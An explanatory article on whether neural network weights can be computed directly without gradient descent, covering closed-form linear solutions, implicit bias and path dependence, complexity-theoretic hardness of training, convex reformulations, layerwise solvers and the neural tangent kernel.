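# Computing neural network weights without gradient descent, and whether the training path shapes what is learned

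## What would it mean to jump straight to trained weights?

An artificial neural network is a function that turns an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into an output, such as a guess at what the photograph shows. Its output depends on many adjustable numbers called weights. Engineers almost never choose the weights by hand. They start with random values and have a computer improve them in many small steps, a process called training. Training a large model takes a great deal of time and hardware. Farhat asks "Do we really need training at all?" in a blog post about an alternative, which would be to compute the finished weights from the data in one go, much as a formula gives the roots of a quadratic equation.

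To jump straight to trained weights, a feasible computation has to produce weights that fit the data and also work on inputs that weren't used to set them. The second condition is easy to overlook, and a model with only two weights is enough to show why it matters.

### Weights, loss and gradient descent

A network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds the products and one more adjustable number called a bias, and passes the sum through a fixed curve called the activation function. One common activation function, the ReLU, leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Units between the input and the output are called hidden units. Even the simplified example network in *Build Your Own Neural Network From Scratch* (2026), a beginner's introduction, has 42 weights and 10 biases, and its output depends on all 52.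 From here on, "weights" includes the biases.

Improving the weights requires a score. The loss is a single number for how far the network's outputs lie from the right answers, often the squared error averaged over many examples. The gradient of the loss lists, for each weight, how fast the loss rises as that weight grows. Moving every weight a little way in the opposite direction therefore lowers the loss. Gradient descent (GD) repeats one rule:

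new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate is a small number that sets the size of the step. An algorithm called backpropagation computes the whole gradient efficiently. *Detailed Derivation of The Backpropagation Algorithm* (Alasmary, 2026) works through it line by line. Most people use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples instead of the full set, so each step takes less computation but is slightly random. The starting weights, or initialisation, are normally random too, because two hidden units that began with identical weights would receive identical changes and stay duplicates throughout training.

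The examples used to compute the loss are the training data. Practitioners hold back other examples, the test data, to check the network after training, because a network can have a low training loss and still do badly on new inputs. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) demonstrated this with CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. A network with about 1.6 million weights reached 100% accuracy on the training photographs and 85.75% on the test photographs. When the researchers gave the training photographs random labels, the same kind of network again reached 100% on the training set but scored 9.78% on the test set, no better than guessing. The training loss alone could not show which network had achieved generalisation, which is correct behaviour on inputs that were not used to set the weights.

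### Linear regression, where the jump works

Without hidden units and an activation function, a neural network reduces to linear regression, in which the output is a weighted sum of the inputs. The trained weights can then be computed directly, by a method students have learned for generations.

We can fit a line a + bx to the points (0, 0), (1, 3) and (2, 3) by minimizing the squared error. This loss is a bowl-shaped function of a and b, with one lowest point, where the gradient is zero. Setting the gradient to zero gives two equations, 3a + 3b = 6 and 3a + 5b = 9. Subtracting the first from the second gives 2b = 3, so we get b = 1.5 and a = 0.5 without a starting guess, a learning rate or repeated steps.

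The general version puts the training inputs in the rows of a table X, the right answers in a list y and the weights in a list w. A zero gradient then means XᵀXw = Xᵀy, the normal equation (Xᵀ is X with its rows and columns exchanged). Its solution is

w = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy

This is a closed-form answer, meaning that a finite formula or a single linear solve gives the weights without improving them step by step. Gradient descent would reach the same weights. The research institute RBC Borealis shows this by solving gradient descent for the linear model in the idealised case of infinitely small steps. This gives a formula for the weights at every moment of training, and as training time grows, those weights approach the normal equation's answer, whatever the starting weights were.

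Solving for the weights with a formula can still take a lot of computation. Farhat puts the amount at roughly nk² + k³ for n examples and k features, so doubling the number of features multiplies the second term by eight. The direct solution also often needs more memory than gradient descent, and people may prefer gradient descent for big problems even when a direct solution exists.

When the data do not determine every weight, XᵀX has no inverse and the formula above fails. The Moore–Penrose pseudoinverse, written X⁺, works whether or not that inverse exists, and gives the weights as w = X⁺y. *Fit without fear* (2021) gives its two forms. With enough independent examples, X⁺ is (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ, which gives the same solution as the normal equation. When weights outnumber examples, it is usually Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹. Infinitely many settings then fit the data equally well, and the pseudoinverse returns the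 minimum-norm solution, the one whose weights have the smallest sum of squares. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) proves that there is always exactly one minimum-norm solution.

### Two weights and one example

The smallest case of this kind has two weights and a single training example. Say the input is (1, 2) and the right answer is 5. Then the weights have to satisfy

w₁ + 2w₂ = 5

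The weights (1, 2) do so, since 1 + 4 = 5, and so do (5, 0). Both are interpolating solutions, meaning that they fit every training example exactly, with a loss of zero. For the new input (0, 1), the output is w₂, so the first model outputs 2 and the second outputs 0.

Gradient descent starting from (0, 0) converges to (1, 2), the same weights the pseudoinverse gives. Suppose the loss is half the squared error and the learning rate is 0.1. The output starts at 0, which is 5 too low. The gradient for this loss is the error times the input, so the first step adds 0.1 × 5 × (1, 2) and the weights become (0.5, 1). The output is now 2.5, so the error has halved. It halves again at every later step, as the weights move through (0.75, 1.5) and (0.875, 1.75) toward (1, 2).

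If training starts from (3, 0) instead, the first output is 3, which is 2 too low, and the weights move through (3.2, 0.4) and (3.3, 0.6) towards (3.4, 0.8). These final weights also fit, because 3.4 + 1.6 = 5. On the new input, the model outputs 0.8.

This happens because every step is a multiple of the training input (1, 2). Moving the weights along (2, −1) doesn't change the output on the training example, since 2 − 2 = 0, so the gradient has no component in that direction. The final weights therefore contain the same amount of (2, −1) as the starting weights. The start (0, 0) contains none, while (3, 0) contains 1.2 times (2, −1), so training from there ends at (1, 2) + 1.2 × (2, −1) = (3.4, 0.8). Because the two directions are at right angles, adding any nonzero multiple of (2, −1) to (1, 2) increases the sum of squares, which is 5 for (1, 2), 12.2 for (3.4, 0.8) and 25 for (5, 0). *From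 Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook, gives the same argument for any number of weights and concludes that gradient descent from zero, in the limit of tiny steps, ends at the minimum-norm solution. From any other start, it ends at the interpolating solution closest to that start, as *Overparameterized Nonlinear Learning* (2018) explains.

So for linear models the jump survives even when weights outnumber data, with one amendment. Writing w₀ for the starting weights, the end point is

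w = w₀ + X⁺(y − Xw₀)

and the start now appears in the formula. This is no small matter, because *Predictive Model Degrees of Freedom in Linear Regression* (2021) shows that by varying the start one can make gradient descent end at any interpolating solution whatever. "The weights that training would have found" has no definite meaning until someone says where training begins.

Fitting the training data, then, does not determine the answer on new inputs. The weights (1, 2) are right if the true rule behind the example is "the first number plus twice the second", and (5, 0) are right if it is "five times the first number", but the one training example fits both rules. *Fit without fear* makes this point for interpolating methods in general. The training data alone cannot explain why some solutions generalise and others do not, since all of them fit it equally well. In practice, the answer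 depends on the training method's implicit bias, which is its tendency to reach some interpolating solutions rather than others with the same loss. A shortcut has its own bias, which is not guaranteed to match the training method's.

Preferring a small norm sometimes works well. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, the 2016 paper with the random-label experiments, reports a minimum-norm solution for MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. It was computed by solving one linear system built from the similarities between all pairs of training images. This took under three minutes on a 24-core workstation, and the solution misread 1.2% of the test digits. But the paper also reports that the norm is a poor guide to a solution's quality. Passing the images through a filter first cut the error to 0.6%, even though the norm rose from about 220 to 390, because the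 change in features mattered more than the size of the weights.

### Same weights, same function or same quality

To judge a shortcut, we first have to decide what it should reproduce. The goal could be the exact weights that training would have produced. It could be the same function, so that the two networks give the same output on every input even if their weights differ. Or it could be only an equally low error rate on new inputs, perhaps with different mistakes.

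Matching the exact weights is too strict a requirement, because different weights can compute the same function. For example, a small network can compute the absolute value of a number x with two ReLU hidden units. One unit multiplies x by 1 and responds to positive numbers, the other multiplies x by −1 and responds to negative numbers, and the output adds the two. Swapping the units, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, changes the list of weights but not the output for any x. Alasmary notes that, as a result, every minimum of the loss has many copies in any network with hidden layers.

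Robert Hecht-Nielsen described this swap symmetry in 1990, and *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) counted the equivalent arrangements it produces. A network with three layers of 512 units has about 10³⁴⁹⁸, and the image-recognition network ResNet50 has 10⁵⁵¹⁰⁹. By comparison, the observable universe has at most about 10⁸² atoms. The arrangement a training run ends in depends only on its random start and other random choices.

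Besides swapping units, one can multiply a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by any positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number without changing the network's output, as *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) explains. There are therefore infinitely many equivalent settings of the weights. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) catalogues more of these transformations, including some inside the attention layers of transformers, the type of network behind today's language models.

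Networks that compute the same function can have very different weights, and blending those weights can produce a network that doesn't work. Averaging the absolute-value network with its swapped twin makes each hidden unit multiply x by (1 − 1)/2 = 0, so the averaged network outputs zero for every input. Something similar happens in real training runs. Konda (2026), in *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic*, trained 50 small transformers from different random seeds to sort elliptic curves (a family of equations studied in number theory) into two classes. Any two of the networks agreed on at least 98.8% of the test curves, and on 99.2% on average. Konda then blended the weights of each pair in varying proportions. For every pair, some blend did much worse than either original network, and the worst blend was right only about 44% of the time on average. The 50 networks would therefore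 look like different solutions if compared by their weights, even though their outputs are nearly the same.

Performing equally well is a much looser standard than computing the same function. Two networks that are each right on 90% of test inputs may disagree on as many as 20% of them, if their errors never overlap. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) lists differences in performance and disagreement on individual predictions as separate measures. Even agreement on a test set is only partial evidence that two networks compute the same function, because a test set usually resembles the training data, and the networks can differ on inputs unlike either.

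A computed network that works as well as the trained one is enough for someone who only needs to read digits. But if the goal is to learn how the trained network would behave by studying the computed one, the two need to implement nearly the same function.

### Three sources of path dependence

The two-weight model ended at different weights depending on where it started. This is called path dependence, which the Alignment Forum post *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* defines as the sensitivity of a model's behaviour to the details of training. These details are anything other than the data, the architecture and the final loss. Three that come up often are the starting weights, the optimiser and the order of the data.

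The runs from (0, 0) and (3, 0) showed the effect of the starting weights. The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into steps, can also change the result. Adam, a very widely used alternative to plain gradient descent, divides each weight's step by a running measure of how large that weight's gradients have been, so weights with large and small gradients move at similar speeds. A lemma in *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning* (Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues, 2017) covers the two-weight example. Started from (0, 0), Adam keeps the two weights equal throughout and ends at (5/3, 5/3). These weights fit the example, since 5/3 + 10/3 = 5, but on the new input (0, 1) they give about 1.67, whereas gradient descent from the same start gave 2.

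The gap can be far wider. Wilson and colleagues built a classification problem in which the first feature of every input is the correct label, two more features are constant, and each remaining feature appears in only one training example. SGD finds a solution that makes no errors on new data. AdaGrad, a relative of Adam, fits the training data just as well but assigns every new input to the same class.

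That problem was designed to be extreme, but more recent work finds milder versions in actual networks. In *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on three scrambled versions of MNIST in succession, starting from the same weights with each optimiser. With Shampoo, which takes account of how changes in one weight affect the gradients of others, the hidden layer used fewer dimensions than with SGD or a variant of Adam, and the network forgot less of the earlier tasks. They conclude that the optimiser helps determine the solution and should be designed as deliberately as architectures are.

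Unlike the other factors, the order of the data makes no difference in the linear case. *Stochastic Gradient/Mirror Descent* (2018) proves that when an exact fit exists, SGD with small enough steps always converges to the interpolating solution nearest its starting point. That solution doesn't depend on the order of the examples, so two runs from the same starting point reach the same weights even if they shuffle the data differently.

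Networks with hidden layers have no such guarantee, and the order of their training data seems to matter about as much as their starting weights. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) measured this on language models with 300 million weights, using five runs per condition. The standard deviation of the final loss was 0.0076 when only the starting weights varied, 0.0072 when only the data order varied, and 0.0082 when both did. With five runs each, these figures are hardly distinguishable, but they suggest that either kind of randomness alone produces most of the variation.

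Networks with similar loss can still behave very differently. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) also varied the starting weights and the data order separately. Neither change affected accuracy on inputs like those in training. On unfamiliar kinds of input, the most common outcome was a shift in accuracy of at least 10%, and in the most extreme case, changing just one of the two shifted it by more than 90%.

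How much of training a shortcut would have to imitate depends on whether training's biases can be described without going through training step by step. The Alignment Forum post calls such a description a closed-form inductive bias, meaning a rule for telling which of two candidate networks training is more likely to produce. "The fit closest to the starting weights" is one such rule, which is why the two-weight problem has a one-line answer. *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* describes the alternative as a rule for what forms in the first tenth of training, then another for the next tenth that depends on what has already formed, and so on, with no way to skip to the end.

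## Why is there no general formula for a network's weights?

The normal equation works because the gradient in linear regression is linear in the weights, so solving one linear system finds where it is zero. Adding even a single hidden unit makes the gradient nonlinear in the weights, so this method no longer works.

### Setting the gradient to zero in a two-layer network

Take the smallest possible ReLU network, with one input x, one hidden unit and one output:

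output = a × max(0, ux)

The network has two layers of weights, with u leading into the hidden unit and a leading out of it. Suppose there are two training examples. The right answer is 1 for the input 1 and 2 for the input −1. The loss is half the sum of the squared errors.

If u is positive, the hidden unit responds to the input 1 but outputs zero for −1. The network's outputs are then au and 0, and the loss is ½(au − 1)² + 2. A zero gradient means

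a(au − 1) = 0 and u(au − 1) = 0

These equations multiply the unknowns together, so we can't solve them as a linear system. In this small case, we can see directly that au must equal 1. The weights u = 1, a = 1 satisfy this, as do u = 2, a = 0.5 and infinitely many other pairs, all with a loss of 2. If u is negative, the unit responds to −1 instead, and the same steps give −au = 2, with a loss of only 0.5.

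The zero-gradient equations therefore have infinitely many solutions, some with higher loss than others. Having many pairs with au = 1 is not a problem, since they are rescaled copies of one another. But the solutions with negative u compute a different function with lower loss, and gradient descent may miss them. It reaches the lower loss from u = −0.5 and a = 0.5, but from u = 0.5 and a = 0.5 it ends at au = 1, because the hidden unit outputs zero for −1 and that example then contributes nothing to the gradient.

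In a larger network, each hidden unit outputs zero for some training examples and a nonzero value for the rest. This split is the unit's activation pattern. Every combination of patterns has its own polynomial equations, and adding layers raises the degree of those equations.

### What the hardness results assume

Complexity theory gives reasons to doubt that a cleverer method could solve all these equations quickly. In the late 1980s, Blum and Rivest, in *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete*, studied a network with two hidden nodes and one output node. The network's inputs are all 0 or 1, and each node outputs one of two values, depending on whether a weighted sum passes a threshold. They proved that even deciding whether any weights classify every training example correctly is NP-complete. A fast method for any NP-complete problem would give a fast method for all of them, including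 the travelling salesman problem. Here "fast" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size (polynomial time). Most computer scientists expect that no such method exists, an assumption written as P ≠ NP.

The proof rewrites a known NP-complete puzzle, set splitting, as a training set. In set splitting, items must be sorted into two groups so that no subset on a given list ends up entirely in one group. With items 1, 2 and 3 and the subsets {1, 2} and {2, 3}, one answer is to put item 2 in one group and items 1 and 3 in the other. Blum and Rivest turn each item into a negative example with a single 1 (100, 010 and 001) and each subset into a positive example with a 1 for every member (110 and 011). The input 000 is also positive. Each hidden node defines a plane through the space of inputs, and the two planes together must cut off all the negative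 examples without cutting off any positive one. The items whose examples a plane cuts off form a group. Because 000 must not be cut off, a plane that cut off both 100 and 010 would also cut off their sum, 110, which is positive. Weights that fit the examples therefore give a solution to the puzzle. Six more examples, in three extra dimensions, rule out other ways for the output node to combine the hidden nodes.

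Blum and Rivest point out that a training problem may be hard for one network and easy for another. Their example is a three-node network whose output node computes "one or the other but not both". Training this network is also NP-complete if the inputs may take three values. Yet a single threshold node can classify the same examples if it also receives the products of all pairs of inputs, and linear programming finds its weights in polynomial time. The hard part is finding good hidden nodes, and replacing them with a fixed set of features removes that difficulty, although the number of inputs grows from n to roughly n².

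In *Training Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-complete*, Abrahamsen, Kleist and Miltzow (2021) determined exactly how hard training is for networks with real-valued weights. The class ∃ℝ, short for the existential theory of the reals, contains the problems that can be reduced to deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities with integer coefficients has a solution in real numbers. The ∃ℝ-complete problems are the hardest in this class. They are at least as hard as the NP-complete problems, and experts believe they are harder. Training leads to polynomial equations, as in the two-weight example, and the paper proves the converse, that any such system can be turned into a training problem.

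The proof by Abrahamsen and colleagues uses only one hidden layer, three output units, data made of zeros and ones, and the identity as activation function (so each unit passes on its sum). But it requires a training error of exactly zero and a network with carefully chosen missing connections. The same problems would be easy if every unit were connected to every unit in the next layer. They regard the theorem as an indication of practical difficulty, "but not as an ultimate truth".

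Bertschinger, Hertrich and colleagues (2022) proved in *Training Fully Connected Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-Complete* that the same hardness holds without the artificial architecture. Their result applies to a fully connected ReLU network with two inputs, one hidden layer and two outputs, even when the data contain only 13 different labels. With one output instead of two, the problem is only NP-complete.

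They also proved that for any algebraic number, meaning any root of a polynomial with integer coefficients, there is a training set of ordinary fractions that this small network can fit exactly, but only with weights from which that number can be recovered by ordinary arithmetic. One such number is the real root of x⁵ − x − 1 = 0, which is about 1.167. Algebraists have known since the 19th century that it can't be obtained from whole numbers by adding, subtracting, multiplying, dividing and taking roots. So no formula made of these operations can give the best weights for every training set. *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (2024), a catalogue of such problems, notes that training might even be undecidable for activation functions that involve exponentials, such as the S-shaped sigmoid. That would mean no algorithm answers the question correctly in every case.

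All of these theorems are about the worst case. They show that any fast exact method fails on some training sets, and the proofs use sets constructed for that purpose. Photographs and text may be much easier. Bertschinger and colleagues mention the art gallery problem, which is to find the fewest guards who can watch over a building of a given shape. It is also ∃ℝ-complete, yet custom-made methods solve it well in practice. Gradient descent likewise trains networks with millions of units without any general guarantee.

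The hardness results also concern finding an exact optimum, whereas real networks store their weights to limited precision, and a training loss slightly above the minimum is usually acceptable. Neither Abrahamsen and colleagues nor Bertschinger and colleagues know whether getting close to the minimum is equally hard. Blum and Rivest cite an earlier result by Stephen Judd that getting even two-thirds of the examples right is NP-complete, but Judd's networks have irregular connections.

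Making the network large enough can also remove the difficulty. A two-layer network with more hidden units than training examples can always fit them exactly, unless two examples give different answers for the same input. The hard cases therefore need a network that is small relative to its data. The theorems also cover only training error, and according to Bertschinger and colleagues, they have no direct implications for how hard it is to learn something that generalises. They rule out an exact formula for all data, but a shortcut that works on typical data remains possible.

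### Exact methods for small ReLU networks

For a small enough network, one can find the best weights by trying every activation pattern, meaning every choice of which examples each hidden unit responds to. Fixing the pattern makes each unit linear on the examples it responds to and zero on the others. *Understanding Deep Neural Networks with Rectified Linear Units* (Arora, Basu and colleagues, 2016) uses this in an algorithm that first rescales each unit so that its outgoing weight is +1 or −1, which removes the products of unknowns. Each combination of signs and patterns then gives a problem close to linear regression, with added inequalities that keep each unit in its assigned pattern. The algorithm solves all these problems and keeps the best answer.

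The two-weight network requires solving four such problems. With an outgoing weight of +1, the best loss is 2 if the unit responds to the input 1, and 0.5 if it responds to −1. With an outgoing weight of −1, the network can do no better than output zero everywhere, for a loss of 2.5. The lowest loss is therefore 0.5, at u = −2, a = 1.

With m hidden units, d inputs and n examples, the running time is about 2ᵐ × nᵈᵐ, times a polynomial. For five hidden units, ten inputs and 100 examples, nᵈᵐ alone is 10¹⁰⁰. No algorithm can avoid exponential growth in the number of inputs unless P = NP. The method also applies only to networks with one output. The work of Bertschinger and colleagues implies that extending it to two would make ∃ℝ no harder than NP, which explains why nobody has done so.

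Pilanci and Ergen (2020), in *Neural Networks are Convex Regularizers*, found a way to handle all the patterns in a single problem. They start from a two-layer ReLU network with one output and add a common penalty, β/2 times the sum of all squared weights, to the loss. They then list the patterns that a hidden unit could have on the training data, numbered 1 to P. For pattern i, let Dᵢ be a table with a 1 on its diagonal for each example the unit responds to and zeros elsewhere. As before, X holds the training inputs and y the right answers. The new problem is to minimise

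½‖Σᵢ DᵢX(vᵢ − wᵢ) − y‖² + β Σᵢ (‖vᵢ‖ + ‖wᵢ‖)

subject to (2Dᵢ − I)Xvᵢ ≥ 0 and (2Dᵢ − I)Xwᵢ ≥ 0 for every i

Here ‖v‖ is the length of a list of numbers v. Each vᵢ represents a hidden unit with a positive outgoing weight and is the product of that unit's incoming and outgoing weights, so two sets of unknowns become one. The wᵢ do the same for units with negative outgoing weights. The inequalities ensure that a unit assigned to pattern i has that pattern. The penalty changes from squares to lengths because, among all the rescaled copies of a unit, the penalty is smallest when the incoming and outgoing weights have equal size, and it then equals β times the length of their product.

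This problem is convex, so any local minimum is also a global one. Its penalty sets many of the vᵢ and wᵢ to exactly zero, and each nonzero one becomes a hidden unit. The two-example problem has two patterns, and for β = 0.1 its solution is v₁ = 0.9 and v₂ = −1.9, with both w's zero. Splitting each v evenly into factors u and a gives one hidden unit with u and a both about 0.95 and another with u = −1.38 and a = 1.38. The penalty makes the outputs, 0.9 and 1.9, slightly lower than the right answers.

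This network has two hidden units, while the original had one. Pilanci and Ergen's theorem holds only if the network has at least as many hidden units as the convex solution requires, a number that never needs to exceed n + 1. The reformulation therefore replaces the awkward one-unit problem with a wider network whose best weights are easier to find, and leaves the one-unit problem unsolved. Gradient descent could still get stuck in the wider network if both hidden units started with positive u.

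The cost depends on the number of patterns. If the inputs have r independent features, then

P ≤ 2 × [C(n−1, 0) + C(n−1, 1) + … + C(n−1, r−1)]

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Two examples with one feature give 2, as above. But 100 examples with ten independent features allow up to about 3.8 trillion patterns, each with its own vᵢ and wᵢ. Standard solvers need time of order d³r³(n/r)³ʳ, which is polynomial in the number of examples but exponential in r. Networks for images can get around this in part, because their first layer often looks at patches of 3 × 3 pixels, which keeps r at 9.

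Solvers for the convex problem improve their answer step by step, so it is not a closed form in the sense used here. The stated penalty determines the optimum, and the starting weights and the order of the data do not affect how low the final loss is, though several solutions can tie. As β shrinks towards zero, the result approaches the interpolating solution with the smallest penalty, a counterpart of the minimum-norm solution for linear models. A network trained without this penalty, or stopped early, may be far from that solution.

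Pilanci and Ergen's tests were small. On five data points, the convex program always found the optimum, while SGD often got stuck with eight hidden units and succeeded more often with 15 or 50. For larger problems, they sampled some of the patterns and ignored the rest. They tried this on a two-class subset of CIFAR-10, with n = 106 and 12 hidden units. The version with the lowest loss and highest test accuracy needed an SGD training run first, because it took some of its patterns from the trained network.

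Later work extended the approach to more architectures. *Implicit Convex Regularizers of CNN Architectures* (2020) gives convex programs for some two- and three-layer convolutional networks, which apply the same weights to every patch of an image, and proves that these programs can be solved in polynomial time. *Convex Relaxations of ReLU Neural Networks Approximate Global Optima in Polynomial Time* (2024) lists exact reformulations for transformers and deeper networks, but it seeks approximate optima because exact algorithms are often intractable in practice, even for two-layer networks. Sampling is also still used, and *Adversarial Training of Two-Layer Polynomial and ReLU Activation Networks via Convex Optimization* (2024) reports that the networks perform well even with a small subset of the patterns.

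### Random hidden layers

Sampling patterns makes part of the hidden layer random. Several older methods draw all the hidden weights at random, never change them, and compute only the output weights. Because the hidden layer is fixed, finding the output weights is an ordinary linear regression on the hidden units' outputs, which can be solved with one pseudoinverse.

In the two-example problem, suppose the random draws for two hidden units are u = 0.5 and u = −1.2. The first unit outputs 0.5 for the input 1, and the second outputs 1.2 for the input −1. To fit both examples exactly, the output weights must be 1/0.5 = 2 and 2/1.2 ≈ 1.67. But if both draws have the same sign, which happens half the time, both units output 0 for one of the examples, and no output weights can fit it. With ten hidden units, the chance of this falls to 1 in 512. Random hidden layers generally need to be wide because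 they contain useful units only by chance.

The methods differ mainly in how they draw the weights. Random features use a distribution chosen so that, with enough units, the network approximates a particular measure of similarity between inputs. Extreme learning machines usually draw the weights without regard to the data. *Closed-Form Last Layer Optimization* (Galashov, Da Costa and colleagues, 2025) lists several related methods, including the random vector functional link network of the 1990s and the broad learning system, which adds width instead of depth. Stochastic configuration networks draw hidden weights under a supervisory mechanism that uses the data. Other data-driven schemes place a unit's bend between training examples with different answers, so that fewer units are wasted.

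In all of these, the solved part is exactly optimal for the hidden layer it receives. How well the whole network compares with a trained one depends on whether the random units happen to capture what matters in the data, and solving for the other weights can't fix a poor set of units. In the 2016 handwritten-digit experiment, for example, a better filter halved the error of a solved model. Galashov and colleagues leave a systematic comparison between their own partly trained networks and the best randomised ones to future work.

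### Solving one layer at a time

Another approach computes the weights of every layer, one layer at a time. *Analytic Network Learning* (Toh, 2018) uses an invertible activation function. In the two-layer case, the method starts with random output weights and works back from the correct outputs. It undoes the final activation, applies the pseudoinverse of the output weights, and undoes the hidden activation. This gives targets for the hidden units, and least squares finds the hidden weights that best fit them. The method then runs the data through those hidden weights and solves for output weights to replace the random ones. For deeper networks, it repeats the procedure for each layer.

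Toh compared two-layer networks of this kind with a standard gradient-trained network from the Matlab software on 41 small and medium-sized data tables from the UCI repository, such as measurements of iris flowers and samples of glass. The solved networks averaged 82.03% accuracy and the trained ones 82.36%. The solved networks needed less than a tenth of the processor time, and their accuracy varied less between trials. However, the method has to hold the pseudoinverse of the whole data table in memory, and tables like these are a much less demanding test than large image or text collections.

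Even without gradient descent, what a network learns still depends on its random starting weights. In one of Toh's tests, five-layer networks learned a wavy curve from eight points. They fitted the points almost perfectly, with a total squared error below 10⁻¹², whether or not Toh first multiplied the starting weights by 0.1. But between the points, the total squared error was about 1.25 million with the original weights and 124 with the smaller ones.

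None of this contradicts the hardness theorems. Least squares at each layer minimises the distance to targets that came from random weights, not the loss of the whole network. Exact fits are also unsurprising in large networks. On 1,500 points arranged in spirals, Toh's training error fell to zero once the last hidden layer had 1,500 units, one for each point.

Tomic, Matos-Carvalho and Beko (2024), in *A Closed-form Solution for Weight Optimization in Fully-connected Feed-forward Neural Networks*, also send targets backwards and solve each layer by least squares. A single pass is enough if different inputs always have different answers. In classification, many inputs share an answer, so the method needs a few passes and is therefore iterative, despite the term "closed-form" in the title. Tomic and colleagues say it is much faster than existing methods, with competitive accuracy.

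In *Deep Layer-wise Networks Have Closed-Form Weights*, Tzu Wu, Masoomi and colleagues (2022) study networks built one layer at a time, where each layer gets its weights in a single forward pass before the next is added. They prove that a formula called the kernel mean embedding, essentially an average of the examples after a fixed transformation, gives the optimal weights for such a network. This is a different problem from ordinary training, which adjusts all layers together so that early layers can adapt to later ones.

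### Solving the last layer at every step

Galashov and colleagues combine a formula with gradient descent. They compute the last layer and train everything before it. If φ is the table of the last hidden layer's outputs, with one column per example, and Y holds the right answers, the best last layer for the squared error is

W = Yφᵀ(φφᵀ + βI)⁻¹

where β again penalises large weights. After each gradient step on the earlier layers, the method solves for W again. This doesn't complicate backpropagation. At the best W, a small change in W has no effect on the loss to first order, so the gradient for the earlier layers is the same as if W were fixed.

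With small batches, the solved layer would fit each batch too closely, and its weights would change sharply from one batch to the next. Galashov and colleagues therefore replace the penalty on large weights with a penalty on moving far from the previous W. They tested this on the QM9 dataset, predicting 12 properties of about 133,000 small molecules, and it worked better than ordinary SGD with the same squared-error loss. In one comparison, the test error was 0.836 with the solved layer and 1.036 without it. When Adam trained the earlier layers, the two methods performed about equally well.

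Classification networks are usually trained with cross-entropy loss, which depends on the probability the network assigns to the right class. Unlike squared error, it gives no closed-form solution for the last layer's weights. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, networks whose last layer was solved for squared error reached 68.6% accuracy, compared with 66.2% for ordinary cross-entropy training. On ImageNet, which has ten times as many classes, the same method did better than ordinary squared-error training but worse than cross-entropy training. The extra solves typically slowed training by 10–15% with large batches, and by a factor of up to 2.4 with small batches and a very wide last layer.

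Even if the last layer is solved for, the result still depends on where the earlier layers start. In the network with weights u and a, the best a for any positive u is 1/u, which always gives a loss of 2. The gradient for u is therefore zero, so a network that starts with positive u never reaches the better solutions where u is negative.

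## When can all of training be replaced by one step?

Linear regression has a one-line solution because changing a weight by a given amount always has the same effect on the output for a given input. In a network with hidden units, such as the one-unit network a × max(0, ux), that effect depends on the other weights.

Very wide networks largely avoid this problem. When a hidden layer has a huge number of units, each weight needs to move only a little for the output to change a lot, so the gradients stay almost the same throughout training. In the idealised infinite-width limit, where layers have infinitely many units, the gradients don't change at all, so a single linear solve gives the outputs of the fully trained network.

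### The neural tangent kernel

A gradient step on one training example changes the output on that example and usually on other inputs too. The neural tangent kernel (NTK) measures this effect. For two inputs x and x′, it is

Θ(x, x′) = Σ (∂f(x)/∂w) × (∂f(x′)/∂w), summed over all weights w

Here f(x) is the network's output on x, and ∂f(x)/∂w is how fast that output rises as w grows. If the output on x′ is too low by e, a small gradient step on x′ with learning rate η raises the output on x by about η × e × Θ(x, x′).

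This is exact for a linear model. The two-weight model was trained on the input (1, 2), whose kernel value with the new input (0, 1) is 1 × 0 + 2 × 1 = 2. At the first training step, the learning rate was 0.1 and the output on (1, 2) was 5 too low, so the step raised the output on (0, 1) by 0.1 × 5 × 2 = 1.

For the one-unit network with positive u, Θ(1, 1) is u² + a². Training from u = a = 0.5 to fit an output of 1 ends at u = a = 1, so the kernel grows from 0.5 to 2. A forecast based on the starting kernel would be very inaccurate.

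Now take n hidden units and divide by √n to keep the output at a reasonable size:

output = (1/√n) × Σ aᵢ max(0, uᵢx)

Suppose every weight starts as a random number with mean 0 and variance 1. Θ(1, 1) is then an average over the n units, where a unit with positive uᵢ contributes uᵢ² + aᵢ² and any other unit contributes zero. With many units, this average is close to 1 whatever the random draw. To raise the output by 1, gradient descent has to move a typical weight by only about 1/√n, which is 0.01 for 10,000 units. These small changes hardly alter the average, so the kernel stays near 1.

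Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, introduced the kernel and proved that fully connected networks of any depth behave this way. As the hidden layers widen, the kernel at the start of training approaches a fixed function that depends only on the depth, the activation function and the variance of the starting weights. The kernel then stays constant during training. They also point out that the squared error is convex in the network's outputs, even though it is not convex in the weights. With a fixed kernel, training can be described entirely in terms of outputs, so the bad solutions that trapped the one-unit network are no longer an obstacle.

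Their proof takes the layer widths to infinity one after another. *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* (Arora, Du and colleagues, 2019) proves a version for ReLU networks of finite width. If the layers are wide enough and the starting outputs are close enough to zero, the fully trained network's output on any given test input is, with high probability, arbitrarily close to the kernel's prediction.

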